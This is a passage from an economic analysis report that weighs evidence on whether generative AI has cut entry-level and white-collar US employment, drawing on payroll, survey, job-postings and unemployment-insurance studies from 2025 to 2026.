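*You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026), a Census Bureau working paper, provides a better outside check because it uses government records that link workers to their employers. Tucker studied people aged 22 to 24 and grouped them by industry and state, since the data don't include occupations. This measures exposure less precisely, because a receptionist at a building firm is counted under construction and a cleaner employed by a software company is counted under software.

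Even so, the results resemble those from ADP. In the most AI-exposed fifth of industry-state combinations, young people's employment fell by 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, after statistical adjustments, while employment in less-exposed industries stayed stable. In the ADP data, employment at about the same time was 15% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace. Tucker also found that most of the decline came from fewer hires and that the pattern appeared in most sectors. Earnings of young workers in the most exposed industries grew slightly more slowly.

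The hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025, but this is mostly not good news, because the rate can recover without the lost jobs returning. An industry with 100 young workers that hires 10 each quarter has a hiring rate of 10%. If its young workforce shrinks to 88, it needs to hire only 8.8 people a quarter to return to that rate. Those hires replace the people who leave but don't restore the 12 lost jobs.

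Tucker found that hiring began to drop immediately after ChatGPT came out, which is very early for an effect of AI. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors found a clear decline only in 2024 when they used their broadest controls. Employers might have stopped hiring in anticipation of AI's effects, but that would be a remarkably quick response to a new chatbot. Tucker also found some signs that trends had shifted around the start of the pandemic and estimated that monetary policy might account for up to a quarter of the decline.

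Tucker's figures are good evidence that the weakness among young workers isn't limited to ADP's clients, but weaker evidence that AI caused it.

### The dashboard's latest reading

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) launched the Canaries Dashboard with ADP in June to update the study's main results every month. It follows about 25,000 firms that have been in the data for five years. The five-year window moves forward each month, so the set of firms changes slightly and the dashboard's numbers won't match the study's exactly.

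The first release, described in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), had data through April 2026. From November 2022, employment of 22–25-year-olds fell 3.8% a year in exposed occupations and grew 2.0% a year in the least exposed. Over the whole period, it fell by about 12% in the exposed occupations and rose by about 7% in the least exposed. Among workers of all ages, employment grew 1.1% a year in the most exposed occupations and 2.0% a year in the least exposed.

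In its update of 21 October 2026, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab still reported that the declines among young workers in exposed jobs "not only persist, but deepen". It also found muted signs of a similar pattern among workers up to age 34. If AI affects junior employees first and then more senior ones, as Amodei expects, the pattern should spread to older groups. The lab's first release had already described the same age range, so the update gives no clear sign that the pattern has spread further.

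The dashboard's separate figures for men and women suggest the gap may now be widening more slowly. The table shows annual changes in employment among 22–25-year-olds.

| Workers and AI exposure | Average since November 2022 | Past year |
|---|---|---|
| Women, most exposed | −4.5% | −5.4% |
| Women, least exposed | +1.3% | −3.6% |
| Men, most exposed | −2.5% | −3.1% |
| Men, least exposed | +2.7% | +1.1% |

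Employment in the most exposed jobs fell faster in the past year than before, but the least exposed jobs weakened even more. The gap between the two groups was 1.8 points for women in the past year, compared with an average of 5.8 points a year since ChatGPT's release. For men it was 4.2 points, down from 5.2. The least exposed group is small, so its figures may be erratic, especially for women. But if cleaning and care jobs for young women are disappearing almost as fast as office jobs, something besides AI is probably also holding back young workers.

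## Recent graduates and entry-level job postings

Unemployment among recent US college graduates fell from 5.7% in the first quarter of 2026 to 5.2% in the third. Over the same period, the share of employed graduates whose jobs don't usually require a degree rose slightly. Both figures are relevant to Amodei's forecast because recent graduates are the people most likely to apply for the entry-level white-collar jobs it covers.

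The Federal Reserve Bank of New York calculates these figures from the household survey. According to Poleg's *Graduate unemployment*, the bank counts people aged 22 to 27 with at least a bachelor's degree, excludes current students, adjusts for seasonal variation and averages three months at a time. In the table, the rate for all workers is the average of the official monthly rates.

| Quarter of 2026 | Graduate unemployment | All workers | Graduate underemployment | Source for graduates |
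|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5.7% | 4.3% | 41.5% | New York Fed |
| Second | 5.6% | 4.3% | 42% | Catrinescu |
| Third | 5.2% | 4.1% | 42.5% | *College graduate unemployment eases* |

The first row is from the New York Fed's *The Labor Market for Recent College Graduates*. The other two are second-hand. *The Capability Transfer* (Catrinescu, 2026) cites the bank for the second quarter, and *College graduate unemployment eases* (2026), from the local news site FingerLakes1.com, reported the third. *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (Gaines, 2026) gives 5.7% for June instead of 5.6%. The bank has published both 5.6% and 5.7% for early 2026. It revises recent months, so a difference of 0.1 points means little.

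### Graduates against other workers and earlier years

In the third quarter, the unemployment rate for recent graduates was about 1.1 percentage points above the rate for all workers, though for decades it had been lower. *New U.S. college grads now have higher unemployment than the average worker* (Olson, 2026) reports that about 7% of recent graduates were unemployed in 2010, compared with close to 10% of the whole workforce. Based on 12-month averages, the graduates' advantage disappeared in February 2019, and the gap has widened almost every year since.

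That was nearly four years before ChatGPT's release, so AI can't have started the decline, though it may have added to it. The New York Fed (2026) puts graduate unemployment at 3.6% in March 2019 and 5.6% in March 2026. The overall rate rose from 3.8% to 4.3% between those months. Graduate unemployment therefore rose by about 1.5 points more than the overall rate, but the pandemic also affected hiring during those seven years.

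Young people without degrees are still worse off than graduates, with an unemployment rate that Olson puts at 7.2%. Conversable Economist's *Are the Entry Level Jobs Drying Up for Young Adults* (2025) describes research by Alexander Cline and Barış Kaymak of the Cleveland Fed, which found that people aged 22 to 27 with only a high school education have consistently had higher unemployment than graduates of the same age. A degree still gives young people an advantage over others their age, but it no longer makes up for a lack of experience.

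The class of 2026's entry into the job market provides a sharper test. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used the household survey to follow people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and were no longer studying. In earlier years, this group's unemployment rate was nearly two percentage points higher in June, July and August than in other months because new graduates were looking for work. If AI had closed off many entry-level jobs by 2026, the rate should have been unusually high that summer.

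Fairlie and Wu found that the unemployment rate for recent graduates followed its normal seasonal pattern in summer 2026 and didn't rise significantly relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. When they also counted graduates who said they wanted a job but weren't actively looking, the rate was nearly two percentage points higher, but they still found no significant increase that summer.

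The comparison covers the previous four years, so it is better at detecting a sudden change in 2026 than a slow one. If AI had already been hurting graduates in 2024 and 2025, 2026 would look normal next to those summers. The survey also includes few people in such a narrow group, so it could miss a modest effect. Still, the result is evidence against the fastest version of Amodei's forecast, in which graduates would have struggled far more in 2026 than the year before.

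### How underemployment can hide lost jobs

The underemployment rate is meant to count graduates who settle for work in shops and cafés, whom the unemployment rate misses. The New York Fed calls an occupation a college job if at least half the people working in it say it requires a bachelor's degree. The underemployment rate is the share of employed graduates who work in any other occupation.

Out of every 1,000 recent graduates in the labor force in the third quarter, 52 were unemployed, 403 had jobs that don't usually require a degree and 545 had jobs that usually do. If AI eliminated 50 of those 545 jobs and all 50 people found work in shops and cafés, unemployment would stay at 5.2% but underemployment would rise to 47.8%. If they all kept looking instead, unemployment would rise to 10.2%. Underemployment would also rise, to 44.9%, because the same 403 people would be a larger share of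 the graduates who still had jobs.

The same arithmetic makes the fall in unemployment during 2026 less encouraging. In the first quarter, 57 of every 1,000 graduates were unemployed, 391 were underemployed and 552 had college jobs. By the third quarter, five fewer were unemployed, seven fewer had college jobs and 12 more were underemployed. Changes this small could be due to chance or revisions, but they give no sign that unemployment fell because employers were offering graduates more college jobs.

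However, underemployment had risen only slightly over the three years to early 2026, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026*, and it was higher as recently as 2017. If AI had pushed many graduates into jobs below their qualifications, the rate should have climbed much more.

Underemployment also doesn't necessarily mean bad work. Poleg points out in *Recent Graduate Underemployment* that it doesn't imply low pay or part-time hours. *College graduate unemployment eases* reports the bank's caution that some graduates gain experience in such jobs before moving on. The measure can also understate bad work. A junior accountant whose firm has given the interesting work to AI still counts as having a college job, because the bank classifies her occupation rather than her daily tasks.

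### The Economic Policy Institute's comparison by occupation

The Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning think tank, tested the AI explanation by comparing young people with and without degrees. It averaged data from the household survey over the 12 months to March 2026 and defined young graduates as people aged 22 to 27 whose highest qualification was a four-year degree. Unlike the New York Fed, it included those still studying.

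The institute measured AI exposure with a score that Gimbel, Kendall and Kulsakdinun built from six earlier studies. The average occupation scores zero, and higher numbers mean greater exposure. Young graduates' jobs averaged 1.00, about the same as those of all graduates (1.07), while the jobs of young people without degrees averaged −0.61. The institute reasoned that if AI were behind the weak job market, young graduates should be doing increasingly worse relative to young people without degrees. But unemployment had risen by similar amounts in both groups over the previous two to three years, and their employment rates had also moved together.

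The institute also found that 85% of young graduates worked in occupational groups that had grown since 2023 (the first four rows below).

| Occupational group | Share of young graduates | Employment change since 2019 | Employment change since 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional and related | 42.1% | +9.7% | +3.1% |
| Management, business and financial | 20.7% | +19.2% | +4.9% |
| Services | 12.5% | +1.4% | +6.2% |
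| Office and administrative support | 9.9% | −7.2% | +2.9% |
| Sales | 7.9% | −10.2% | −0.4% |
| Farming, construction, repair and production | 4.3% | −3.7% | −1.5% |
| Transportation and material moving | 2.7% | +19.1% | +0.6% |

This evidence is weaker than it looks. The growth figures cover workers of all ages, so an occupational group can grow while employers hire fewer beginners, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues found in payroll records. The groups are also very broad, with nurses and programmers both under "professional". The fastest growth since 2023 was in services, which include waiting tables, and a graduate who waits tables is underemployed even though she works in a growing group.

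The comparison of unemployment rates is stronger, but it can miss the effect of AI on graduates if that effect spreads to other young people. Graduates who can't get office jobs compete for jobs that other young people would have taken. An employer choosing between a graduate and a high-school leaver for a receptionist's job may well pick the graduate, so a loss of graduate jobs can raise unemployment among people without degrees. Both groups' unemployment rates would then rise together even if AI had directly affected only graduates.

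The Economic Policy Institute's own explanation is low hiring. In another post in its *Class of 2026* series, it argues that hiring is depressed across industries, including those that employ few graduates, partly because workers are holding on to their jobs. It adds that the information sector, where AI exposure is high and jobs have been disappearing, employs only 2.3% of young graduates.

The institute and Brynjolfsson's team disagree partly because they compare different groups. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors compare exposed occupations with less-exposed ones among people of the same age, while the institute compares graduates with non-graduates. AI could be making it harder for beginners to find work in accounting and software while young people in general struggle for other reasons. The institute makes a good case that AI isn't the main cause of rising youth unemployment, but it doesn't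 show that exposed occupations are hiring as many beginners as before.

### Entry-level postings in 2026

Job postings should change sooner than employment, since an employer can stop advertising long before its staff shrinks. Postings also describe the job, so researchers can identify entry-level jobs directly instead of inferring them from workers' ages.

*Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US report that estimated a gap of 1.5 million white-collar jobs, also found that in industries with widespread AI use, the entry-level share of postings in the year to June 2026 was 3 to 8% below its 2021–2026 average, according to Irwin and Brown. The share hardly changed across the broader economy.

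These are percentages of a share, so the change is smaller than it may sound. If 30% of an industry's postings were normally entry-level, an 8% drop would bring the share to 27.6%. That could happen because entry-level postings fell by 11%, or because all other postings rose by about 12% while the number of entry-level postings stayed the same.

In May 2026, the jobs site Indeed carried 7.5% fewer entry-level postings than a year earlier and 14.7% more senior ones, according to figures collected by Catrinescu. The number of entry-level postings per senior posting therefore fell by nearly a fifth. A general hiring slump would normally reduce both, so employers seem to have been shifting toward experienced workers.

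AI could explain that shift, but so could experienced people's willingness to take junior jobs, which gives employers little reason to train beginners. Catrinescu also reports Indeed's finding that people with more than ten years' experience were the largest group applying for entry-level roles, at 30%. About three quarters of applications came from people with at least three years' experience.

Employers' hiring plans were more encouraging. The National Association of Colleges and Employers asks companies each year how many graduates they intend to hire. According to Catrinescu's summary, the median plan for the class of 2026 changed from a 2.4% cut in the autumn survey to a 5.6% increase in the spring. Companies that recruit on campus are probably larger than the average Indeed advertiser, which may explain some of the difference.

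Larger drops in entry-level postings tend to come from earlier years. Burning Glass Institute's *For Young New York Job Hunters, Entry-Level Roles Are Vanishing* (2026) cites a drop of about 37% in these postings in New York between 2022 and 2024. That period starts near the peak of the pandemic hiring boom, so much of the drop may be a return to normal. It also ends before AI could do most of the work it can do now.

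### How employers rewrote their advertisements

In *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, Wang, Wei and Wang (2026) tried to measure whether the jobs themselves are changing, which a count of postings can't show. They used a sample of more than nine million US job advertisements from January 2021 to June 2025, drawn from Lightcast's collection of 188 million.

Most exposure scores give each occupation a fixed number based on the O*NET catalogue, which updates an occupation's tasks only about every five years. Wang and her co-authors scored each advertisement instead. One AI step extracted the tasks from the text, and another judged whether current AI tools could substantially cut the time each task takes without reducing quality. An advertisement full of such tasks gets a high score.

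Average exposure rose until early 2022, fell through 2023 and then partly recovered. To explain the fall, the researchers divided postings into cells, each combining an occupation, an industry and a level of seniority. If *w* is a cell's share of all postings and *e* its average exposure, overall exposure is the sum of *w* × *e* across cells. It can change in three ways:

change = Σ(Δw × e) + Σ(w × Δe) + Σ(Δw × Δe)

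Δ means a change from the starting value. The first term is reallocation, in which employers advertise fewer of the exposed jobs. The second is redesign, in which they advertise the same jobs with different tasks. The third is the overlap between the two.

Suppose half of all postings are for analysts, with an exposure of 0.8, and half are for site supervisors, with an exposure of 0.2, so the average is 0.5. Later, analysts make up only 40% of postings, and their exposure has dropped to 0.7 because employers now ask them to spend more time with clients. The average is then 0.4. Reallocation accounts for a fall of 0.06 and redesign for 0.05, but these overlap by 0.01, so the total fall is 0.10.

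Wang and colleagues attribute 52% of the actual decline from the third quarter of 2023 onward to reallocation, 39.5% to redesign and the rest to the overlap. Reallocation accounted for 71% of the decline among senior jobs, which were more exposed on average and adjusted earlier. Among junior jobs, all three components contributed substantially.

The 52% is a share of the fall in exposure, so it doesn't mean employers withdrew half of their exposed jobs. Reallocation may not be a response to AI. Software and finance jobs have high exposure scores, and a slump in those industries after the hiring boom would lower average exposure even if nobody used AI. Redesign is harder to explain that way, because it is measured by comparing postings for the same kind of job. But an employer can rewrite a posting without changing what the new hire will do.

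The earlier adjustment among senior jobs doesn't fit well with the idea that AI affects beginners first. But the adjustment was in the mix of jobs on offer, so employers may have shifted senior hiring toward other fields without reducing it. The data end in mid-2025, so they can't show whether senior jobs still adjusted first as AI tools improved.

### What postings miss

Some advertised jobs never lead to a hire. Companies may leave an old advertisement online, collect applications in case someone resigns, or cancel the position when the budget changes. If employers advertise more jobs they don't fill, postings will make the job market look better for graduates than it is.

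One advertisement can also cover many jobs. A large accounting firm might hire 200 graduates through one page on its website. If the firm cuts its intake to 100, the number of postings doesn't change. Employers also hire former interns and friends of staff without advertising.

Experience requirements are the biggest problem for entry-level counts. An employer that adds "two years' experience required" to an otherwise identical advertisement removes an entry-level posting but not the job, though a new graduate can no longer get it. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Entry-level work didn't disappear, PwC finds with 'seniorization'* that the consulting firm PwC found employers asking for more in their entry-level roles. The posting count also misses a graduate's loss when an advertisement still says "entry-level" but the employer picks someone with five years' experience. Indeed's application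 figures suggest this may be common.

### How far this is from half

Indeed's entry-level postings fell 7.5% in a year, much slower than the pace in Amodei's forecast that half of entry-level white-collar jobs would disappear by May 2030 at the latest. If postings kept falling at that rate until then, they would end up about a third below their 2025 level. The employment data don't show a loss of half either. Employment of young workers in AI-exposed occupations is 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with the comparison group.

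If half of the 545 college jobs in the earlier example disappeared and the graduates who held them took jobs that don't require a degree, underemployment would rise from 42.5% to about 71%. Many of those college jobs are in nursing and teaching, which the forecast doesn't cover, so the effect would be smaller. But losing even a quarter as many jobs would raise underemployment to about 50%.

A fall in postings or hiring also doesn't mean that the number of jobs has fallen by the same amount. Suppose a firm has 100 junior employees who stay for two years on average, so it hires 50 a year to replace those who leave. If it cuts hiring by 7.5%, to about 46 a year, it will have about 96 juniors after one year and eventually between 92 and 93. If juniors also stay 26 months instead of 24 because the job market is poor, the firm will still have 100, but outsiders will find it harder to get hired.

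There is some evidence against the idea that AI simply replaces entry-level workers. The University of Chicago economist Anders Humlum pointed Gaines to a study of more than 21,000 US firms by the finance company Ramp and the workforce-data firm Revelio Labs. At the companies that invested most in AI, the number of entry-level employees grew by 12% in the two years after they adopted it. But fast growth may lead companies both to buy more AI and to hire more people, and these companies may be taking business from rivals whose junior staff is shrinking.

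The number of jobs can also fall quickly once hiring stops. If the firm with 100 juniors hired no one and half of them left or moved up as usual, it would have 50 juniors after a year without laying anyone off.

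## Unemployment among workers in AI-exposed occupations

Economists disagree about whether unemployment has risen more among workers in AI-exposed occupations than among others. Anthropic and two research groups outside the government found no meaningful difference since 2022. Several Federal Reserve economists found that it has risen more, mainly because unemployed workers from exposed occupations take longer to get a new job. But even the Fed research suggests AI has added only about 0.2 percentage points to the national unemployment rate.

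### Comparing two groups of workers

Many things besides AI affect the national unemployment rate. To separate them, researchers compare how unemployment changed in two groups over the same period:

relative rise = (E₂ − E₁) − (L₂ − L₁)

E1 and E2 are the unemployment rates of highly exposed workers before and after AI tools spread, and L1 and L2 are the same rates for less-exposed workers. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

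Suppose each group has 1,000 people in the labor force. The number of unemployed rises from 30 to 45 among programmers, accountants and other exposed workers, and from 60 to 70 among cooks, cleaners and other less-exposed workers. The unemployment rate rises by 1.5 percentage points for the exposed group and 1.0 for the less-exposed group, so the relative rise for exposed workers is 0.5 points.

Exposed workers usually have lower unemployment, so comparing only the final rates, 4.5% and 7.0%, would make them look better off. *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation* (Ahn and Carollo, 2026), a paper by two Federal Reserve Board economists, puts average unemployment since 2012 at 3.7% in the most exposed occupations and 7.6% in the least exposed.

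The method assumes that both rates would have changed by the same amount without AI. This is doubtful because the two groups differ. In Anthropic's data from just before ChatGPT's release, the most exposed workers earned 47% more than those with no exposure and were almost four times as likely to have a graduate degree. Ahn and Carollo note that unemployment among less-exposed workers normally reacts more to the business cycle.

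If an ordinary slowdown would have raised unemployment by 1.0 points among less-exposed workers and 0.5 points among exposed workers, and both rates actually rose by 1.0 points, the formula gives zero, even though unemployment among exposed workers rose 0.5 points more than expected. The formula can also overstate AI's effect, since a slump in the software industry would raise unemployment among programmers even without AI.

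### What AI could do and what people use it for

The result also depends on which workers count as exposed. Tyna Eloundou and colleagues developed a score, which the payroll study also used, that measures what AI could do. A task scores 1 if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes, 0.5 if the model would need extra software to do so, and 0 otherwise. An occupation's score is roughly the average across its tasks.

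In March 2026 Anthropic published a study by its economists Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, who built a measure called observed exposure. They start with the tasks that Eloundou's team considered feasible and keep those for which people use Claude often enough at work. A task counts in full if Claude does it automatically and as half if a person works on it with Claude. They then average the tasks, weighting each by how much of the working day it takes.

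Suppose a job consists of four tasks that take equal time. A language model alone could speed up three of them, so the job's potential exposure is 75%. Companies have automated one of the three with Claude, people do the second with Claude's help, and nobody uses Claude for the third. Observed exposure is then (1 + 0.5 + 0 + 0) / 4, or 37.5%.

In computer and mathematical occupations, AI could in theory speed up 94% of the work, but Claude covered only 33%. Eloundou's team rated authorizing prescription refills as fully exposed, for example, but Massenkoff and McCrory report that they had never seen anyone use Claude for it. Legal rules, missing software and the need for human checks can all stop people from using AI for tasks it could do.

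Potential exposure includes tasks that employers may not hand to AI for years. Observed exposure misses work done with other companies' models and gives a lot of weight to programming, for which Claude is especially popular. Massenkoff and McCrory found that the government projects slightly slower job growth in occupations with higher observed exposure, by 0.6 percentage points over ten years for each additional 10 points of exposure. They found no such relationship for potential exposure. This mildly supports the observed measure, although the projections could be wrong.

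In *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California*, Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026) applied both kinds of measure to the same people. They call a claimant highly exposed if their last occupation's score is in the top quarter. The minimum score for that is 0.49 for potential exposure, or about half of the occupation's tasks, and 0.107 for observed exposure. The September 2026 update of their *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* counted about 49,900 new claims a month from highly exposed workers by the potential measure and 65,300 by the observed one, almost a third more.

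### What Anthropic found

Massenkoff and McCrory matched their scores to the household survey, which records unemployed people's previous occupations. They compared the most exposed quarter of workers with the 30% with no observed exposure, such as cooks, bartenders and motorcycle mechanics. Since ChatGPT's release, unemployment had risen slightly more in the exposed group, but the difference was too small to distinguish from zero.

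The economists estimate that their method could detect a relative rise in unemployment of about 1 percentage point. It would easily detect a "Great Recession for white-collar workers", in which unemployment in the most exposed quarter would double from 3% to 6%. It would also detect the dismissal of the most exposed tenth of all workers, which would push national unemployment from 4% to 13%.

The study therefore rules out a white-collar collapse by early 2026, but it could miss a smaller effect that still matters. A quarter of the November 2026 labor force is about 43 million people. If 1% of them, or about 430,000 people, became unemployed, the national unemployment rate would rise by 0.25 points.

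Massenkoff and McCrory also found a possible effect on young people. Unemployment among young workers in exposed occupations was flat, but the monthly rate at which 22–25-year-olds started new jobs in those occupations was on average 14% lower than in 2022, a result that was barely statistically significant. Workers over 25 showed no such drop. The economists caution that the young people who weren't hired may have stayed in their old jobs, taken different ones or returned to school.

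### McCrory's explanation

In a July 2026 essay on X, McCrory used newer data and still found no relative rise in unemployment among workers whose jobs include many tasks that people automate with Claude, as Lichtenberg reported. McCrory also forecast in the essay that AI wouldn't noticeably raise unemployment within a year. The national rate fell from 4.2% in June to 4.0% in November, so the forecast looks good so far. It runs until July 2027, though, and if unemployment rises by then, people will disagree about whether AI caused it.

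McCrory explained the lack of an effect by calling AI's abilities "stubbornly jagged", meaning that a model can do some difficult tasks well but fail at others that seem no harder, so people have to direct the work and catch mistakes. Peregian Digital Hub's *Why AI adoption hasn't yet moved the US labour market* (2026) reproduces some of his evidence. People who know more about a subject succeed more often when they use Claude and recover better from its errors. After six months of use, people have more successful conversations with it. McCrory argued that if AI were good enough on its own, users' experience wouldn't make this difference.

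That is good evidence that human skill still matters, but it doesn't show how many skilled people an employer needs. If AI does half the work in an office of ten accountants, every file may still need a human expert, but seven accountants might be enough. People can therefore lose their jobs to AI well before it can do every task in their occupation. Whether they do depends partly on how much more accounting clients buy when the price falls.

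McCrory's explanation is also less reassuring for beginners, who know the least about their subject. He conceded that hiring of young workers in highly exposed roles had weakened over the past year, and that it was hard to separate AI's part in this from other causes. He also accepted that future models may replace more human work, especially if AI begins to automate innovation. His forecast for the next year is therefore compatible with Amodei's worry about later years.

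### Yale and the Economic Innovation Group

The Budget Lab at Yale University looks for AI's effects in the mix of occupations. If AI were reshaping the economy, the shares of people working as programmers, nurses or clerks should be changing unusually fast. The lab also tracks how long people from highly exposed jobs stay unemployed. Fortune (2026) reports that the lab concluded early in the year that the data "largely reflects stability, not major disruption". Ahn and Carollo cite another Yale finding, that the occupational mix is changing somewhat faster than in the past.

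A stable mix is weak evidence about beginners, because an occupation can keep its size while employers hire fewer of them.

*AI and Jobs* (Eckhardt and Goldschlag, 2025), a report from the Washington think tank Economic Innovation Group, found that the unemployment rate had risen less among workers who were more exposed to AI. It measured exposure with a score that Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans published in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. According to a Brookings review, Eckhardt and Goldschlag repeated the analysis with other exposure measures and reached broadly the same conclusion.

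*What is really happening to jobs?*, a 2026 brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), reran their code with newer data. It found that since 2022, unemployment had risen by 0.77 percentage points among the most exposed fifth of workers and 0.85 points among the least exposed fifth, a difference of −0.08 points, which is practically zero. SIEPR takes this as a sign that the whole job market has softened. But if a softer market usually raises unemployment more among less-exposed workers, AI may still have modestly raised it among the most exposed.

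### Federal Reserve studies that found an effect

In August 2025, St. Louis Fed economists Serdar Ozkan and Nicholas Sullivan reported "a striking correlation" between how common AI was in an occupation and how much its unemployment had risen since 2022, according to CFO Dive. They thought AI might be starting to displace workers. But the correlation was strongest in technology, where companies were also cutting jobs for other reasons.

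In a more detailed July 2026 paper, Ahn and Carollo used Eloundou's scores to sort occupations by the share of tasks AI could speed up. From the end of 2022 to May 2026, unemployment rose by 1.4 percentage points in occupations where that share was at least 75%, such as software developers and data entry clerks. It rose by 0.6 points where the share was between 50% and 75%, and by 0.4 points where it was below 50%.

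They also measured how often employers in each industry mention AI skills in job advertisements. Unemployment rose by just under 1 point where both exposure and this measure of adoption were above average, compared with 0.4 points where both were below average. Among highly exposed workers, the chance of finding a job fell more in industries adopting AI. This makes AI a more plausible cause than exposure scores alone would, though the industries adopting it most include software and banking, which have had other problems.

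Exposed workers weren't losing their jobs much more often, but unemployed ones were taking longer to find new ones. Ignoring people who enter or leave the labor force, the unemployment rate settles at

u = s / (s + f)

where s is the share of workers who lose their jobs each month and f is the share of unemployed people who find one. With figures close to the average for the most exposed occupations, 0.8% and 24%, unemployment is 3.2%. If f falls to 20% and s doesn't change, unemployment rises to 3.8%.

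Three later papers from regional Fed banks support this explanation. *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak 2026), published by the Cleveland Fed in November, found that unemployment had risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among young workers, because people were finding jobs more slowly. *Worker Types, AI Exposure and the Recent Decline in Job-Finding Rates* (Borovičková and Macaluso 2026), from the Richmond Fed, also found that job finding had fallen more among highly exposed workers. People with stable work histories were the worst affected, so the problem isn't limited to beginners.

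In a companion article, *Aggregate or Structural?*, Borovičková and Macaluso (2026) calculated that less-exposed workers account for about half of the national decline in job finding since mid-2023. They call AI exposure "an important but not dominant factor". If whatever made it harder for less-exposed workers to find work also affected exposed workers, AI must account for less than the other half of the decline.

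The implied effect on national unemployment is small. Ahn and Carollo's most exposed group is 4% of the labor force, so a relative rise of 1.0 percentage points in its unemployment rate is about 70,000 people. The group with both high exposure and high adoption is 24% of the labor force. Its relative rise of just under 0.6 points is about 240,000 people, or 0.14 points on the national rate.

Ahn and Carollo estimate, with considerable uncertainty, that the spread of language models has raised the natural rate of unemployment by about 0.2 points. The natural rate is the unemployment rate when the economy is neither booming nor in a slump. A rise in it would last longer than an ordinary downturn, but 0.2 points is a small part of the six-point gap between November's unemployment rate and the 10% in the Davos warning.

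### Why the results differ

The table shows the rise in unemployment since 2022, in percentage points.

| Source | Exposed group | Comparison group | Rise, exposed | Rise, comparison | Relative rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIEPR | Top fifth | Bottom fifth | 0.77 | 0.85 | −0.08 |
| Anthropic | Top quarter | 30% with no exposure | not given | not given | close to zero |
| Ahn and Carollo | At least 75% of tasks exposed | Under 25% of tasks exposed | 1.4 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
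| Ahn and Carollo | High exposure and adoption | Low exposure and adoption | just under 1 | 0.4 | just under 0.6 |

The average for a broad exposed group can hide a large rise in unemployment among a few workers. Ahn and Carollo's two most exposed groups make up 23% of the labor force, and their average rise, weighted by size, is about 0.7 points. That is close to SIEPR's 0.77 points for the most exposed fifth, even though the two sources use different exposure scores.

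The two estimates differ more for the comparison group, where SIEPR finds a rise of 0.85 points and Ahn and Carollo find 0.4. This may be partly due to how researchers treat unemployed people with no recorded occupation. When Ahn and Carollo assign exposure scores to all of them, the least exposed group's rise becomes 0.9 points. They say the overall pattern holds because unemployment still rose more in the most exposed group. But if that group's rise stays near 1.4 points, the gap between the two groups' increases shrinks from 1.0 to about 0.5 points.

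The timing of the Fed results also counts slightly against AI as the explanation. Ahn and Carollo saw signs of recovery in the first half of 2026, when job finding improved among workers with high AI exposure and adoption. AI models were improving and more companies were using them, so if AI were simply replacing workers, job finding should have worsened. Ahn and Carollo suggest that employers may have become less uncertain about what AI can do and about the wider economy.

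### Benefit claims in California

Unemployment insurance records avoid the household survey's small samples. When Californians claim benefits, they choose their previous occupation from a list, which Hyman and colleagues match to AI exposure scores. They found no statewide surge in claims from exposed workers through May 2026. Highly exposed workers, by the measure of potential exposure, accounted for 30.3% of claims in 2023–2025, up from 27.8% in 2017–2019, but the rise wasn't statistically significant.

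Claims did rise after ChatGPT's release among college-educated workers in highly exposed occupations, in the San Francisco Bay Area and in technology industries, and many of these increases lasted into 2026. The researchers also found clear spikes after layoffs that companies had plausibly linked to AI, so such cuts can show up in the data. They caution that the technology industry was also reversing its pandemic hiring boom.

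New unemployment claims mostly measure layoffs. A programmer who loses her job files one initial claim whether she then searches for two months or six, and a graduate who has never worked usually can't claim at all. If AI mainly makes jobs harder to find, as the Fed economists think, new claims could stay flat while unemployment rises.

### How an effect could escape the household survey

Small samples are one problem. If the survey reaches 1,000 young people in exposed occupations and finds 50 unemployed, the rate is 5%, with a margin of error of about 1.4 points either way even if the sample is perfectly random. A true rise of 1 point could easily look like chance. Researchers can average 12 months of data to reduce the noise, but a sudden change then takes longer to show up.

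The survey also classifies unemployed people by their last job, even if they are looking for a different kind of work. Economists at the Dallas Fed give the example of a computer science graduate who never finds work as a programmer. If she last worked in a café, the survey counts her as unemployed from café work, which has little exposure to AI. The economists therefore decided not to compare unemployment rates by occupation.

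Such cases can reverse the result. In the earlier example, unemployment rose from 30 to 45 among 1,000 exposed workers and from 60 to 70 among 1,000 less-exposed ones. If five of the 45 were graduates whom the survey placed in the less-exposed group because of their student jobs, it would show 40 unemployed in the exposed group and 75 in the less-exposed group. The exposed group's unemployment rate would then appear to have risen about 0.4 points less than the other group's, instead of 0.5 points more.

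People looking for their first job often have no recorded occupation, so a comparison by occupation may leave them out. Ahn and Carollo found that unemployed people without exposure scores accounted for 0.2 percentage points of the 0.7-point rise in the national unemployment rate between November 2022 and May 2026. The researchers assigned them the average scores of people with similar education and demographic characteristics who had worked only briefly. This keeps them in the data, but it can't show which jobs they applied for or whether AI contributed to their failure to get one.

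Others never appear as unemployed because they stay at university or stop looking for work. The Dallas Fed economists found fewer young people moving straight into highly exposed jobs from outside the workforce. Between November 2022 and September 2025, the share of people aged 20 to 24 in the most exposed occupations fell from 16.4% to 15.5%. The economists estimated that if everyone behind that decline had become unemployed, the national unemployment rate would have risen by only 0.1 percentage points.

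That is much less than the 0.9-point upper limit implied by the payroll study's 19% shortfall, which also counts growth that exposed jobs missed out on. The Dallas estimate is probably the better guide to national unemployment up to September 2025, but it excludes people over 24, and the Richmond Fed's results suggest that some of them have also found it harder to get work.

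## Interest rates, pandemic hiring and other explanations

Job postings for the occupations most exposed to AI started falling in spring 2022, more than six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. So AI can't have started the slowdown in white-collar hiring, though it may have prolonged it. Fortune (2026) reports that critics of the payroll study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen blamed interest rates, overhiring by technology companies, remote work and the pandemic's after-effects. Others point to the growing number of graduates. Each cause should leave a somewhat different pattern in the data.

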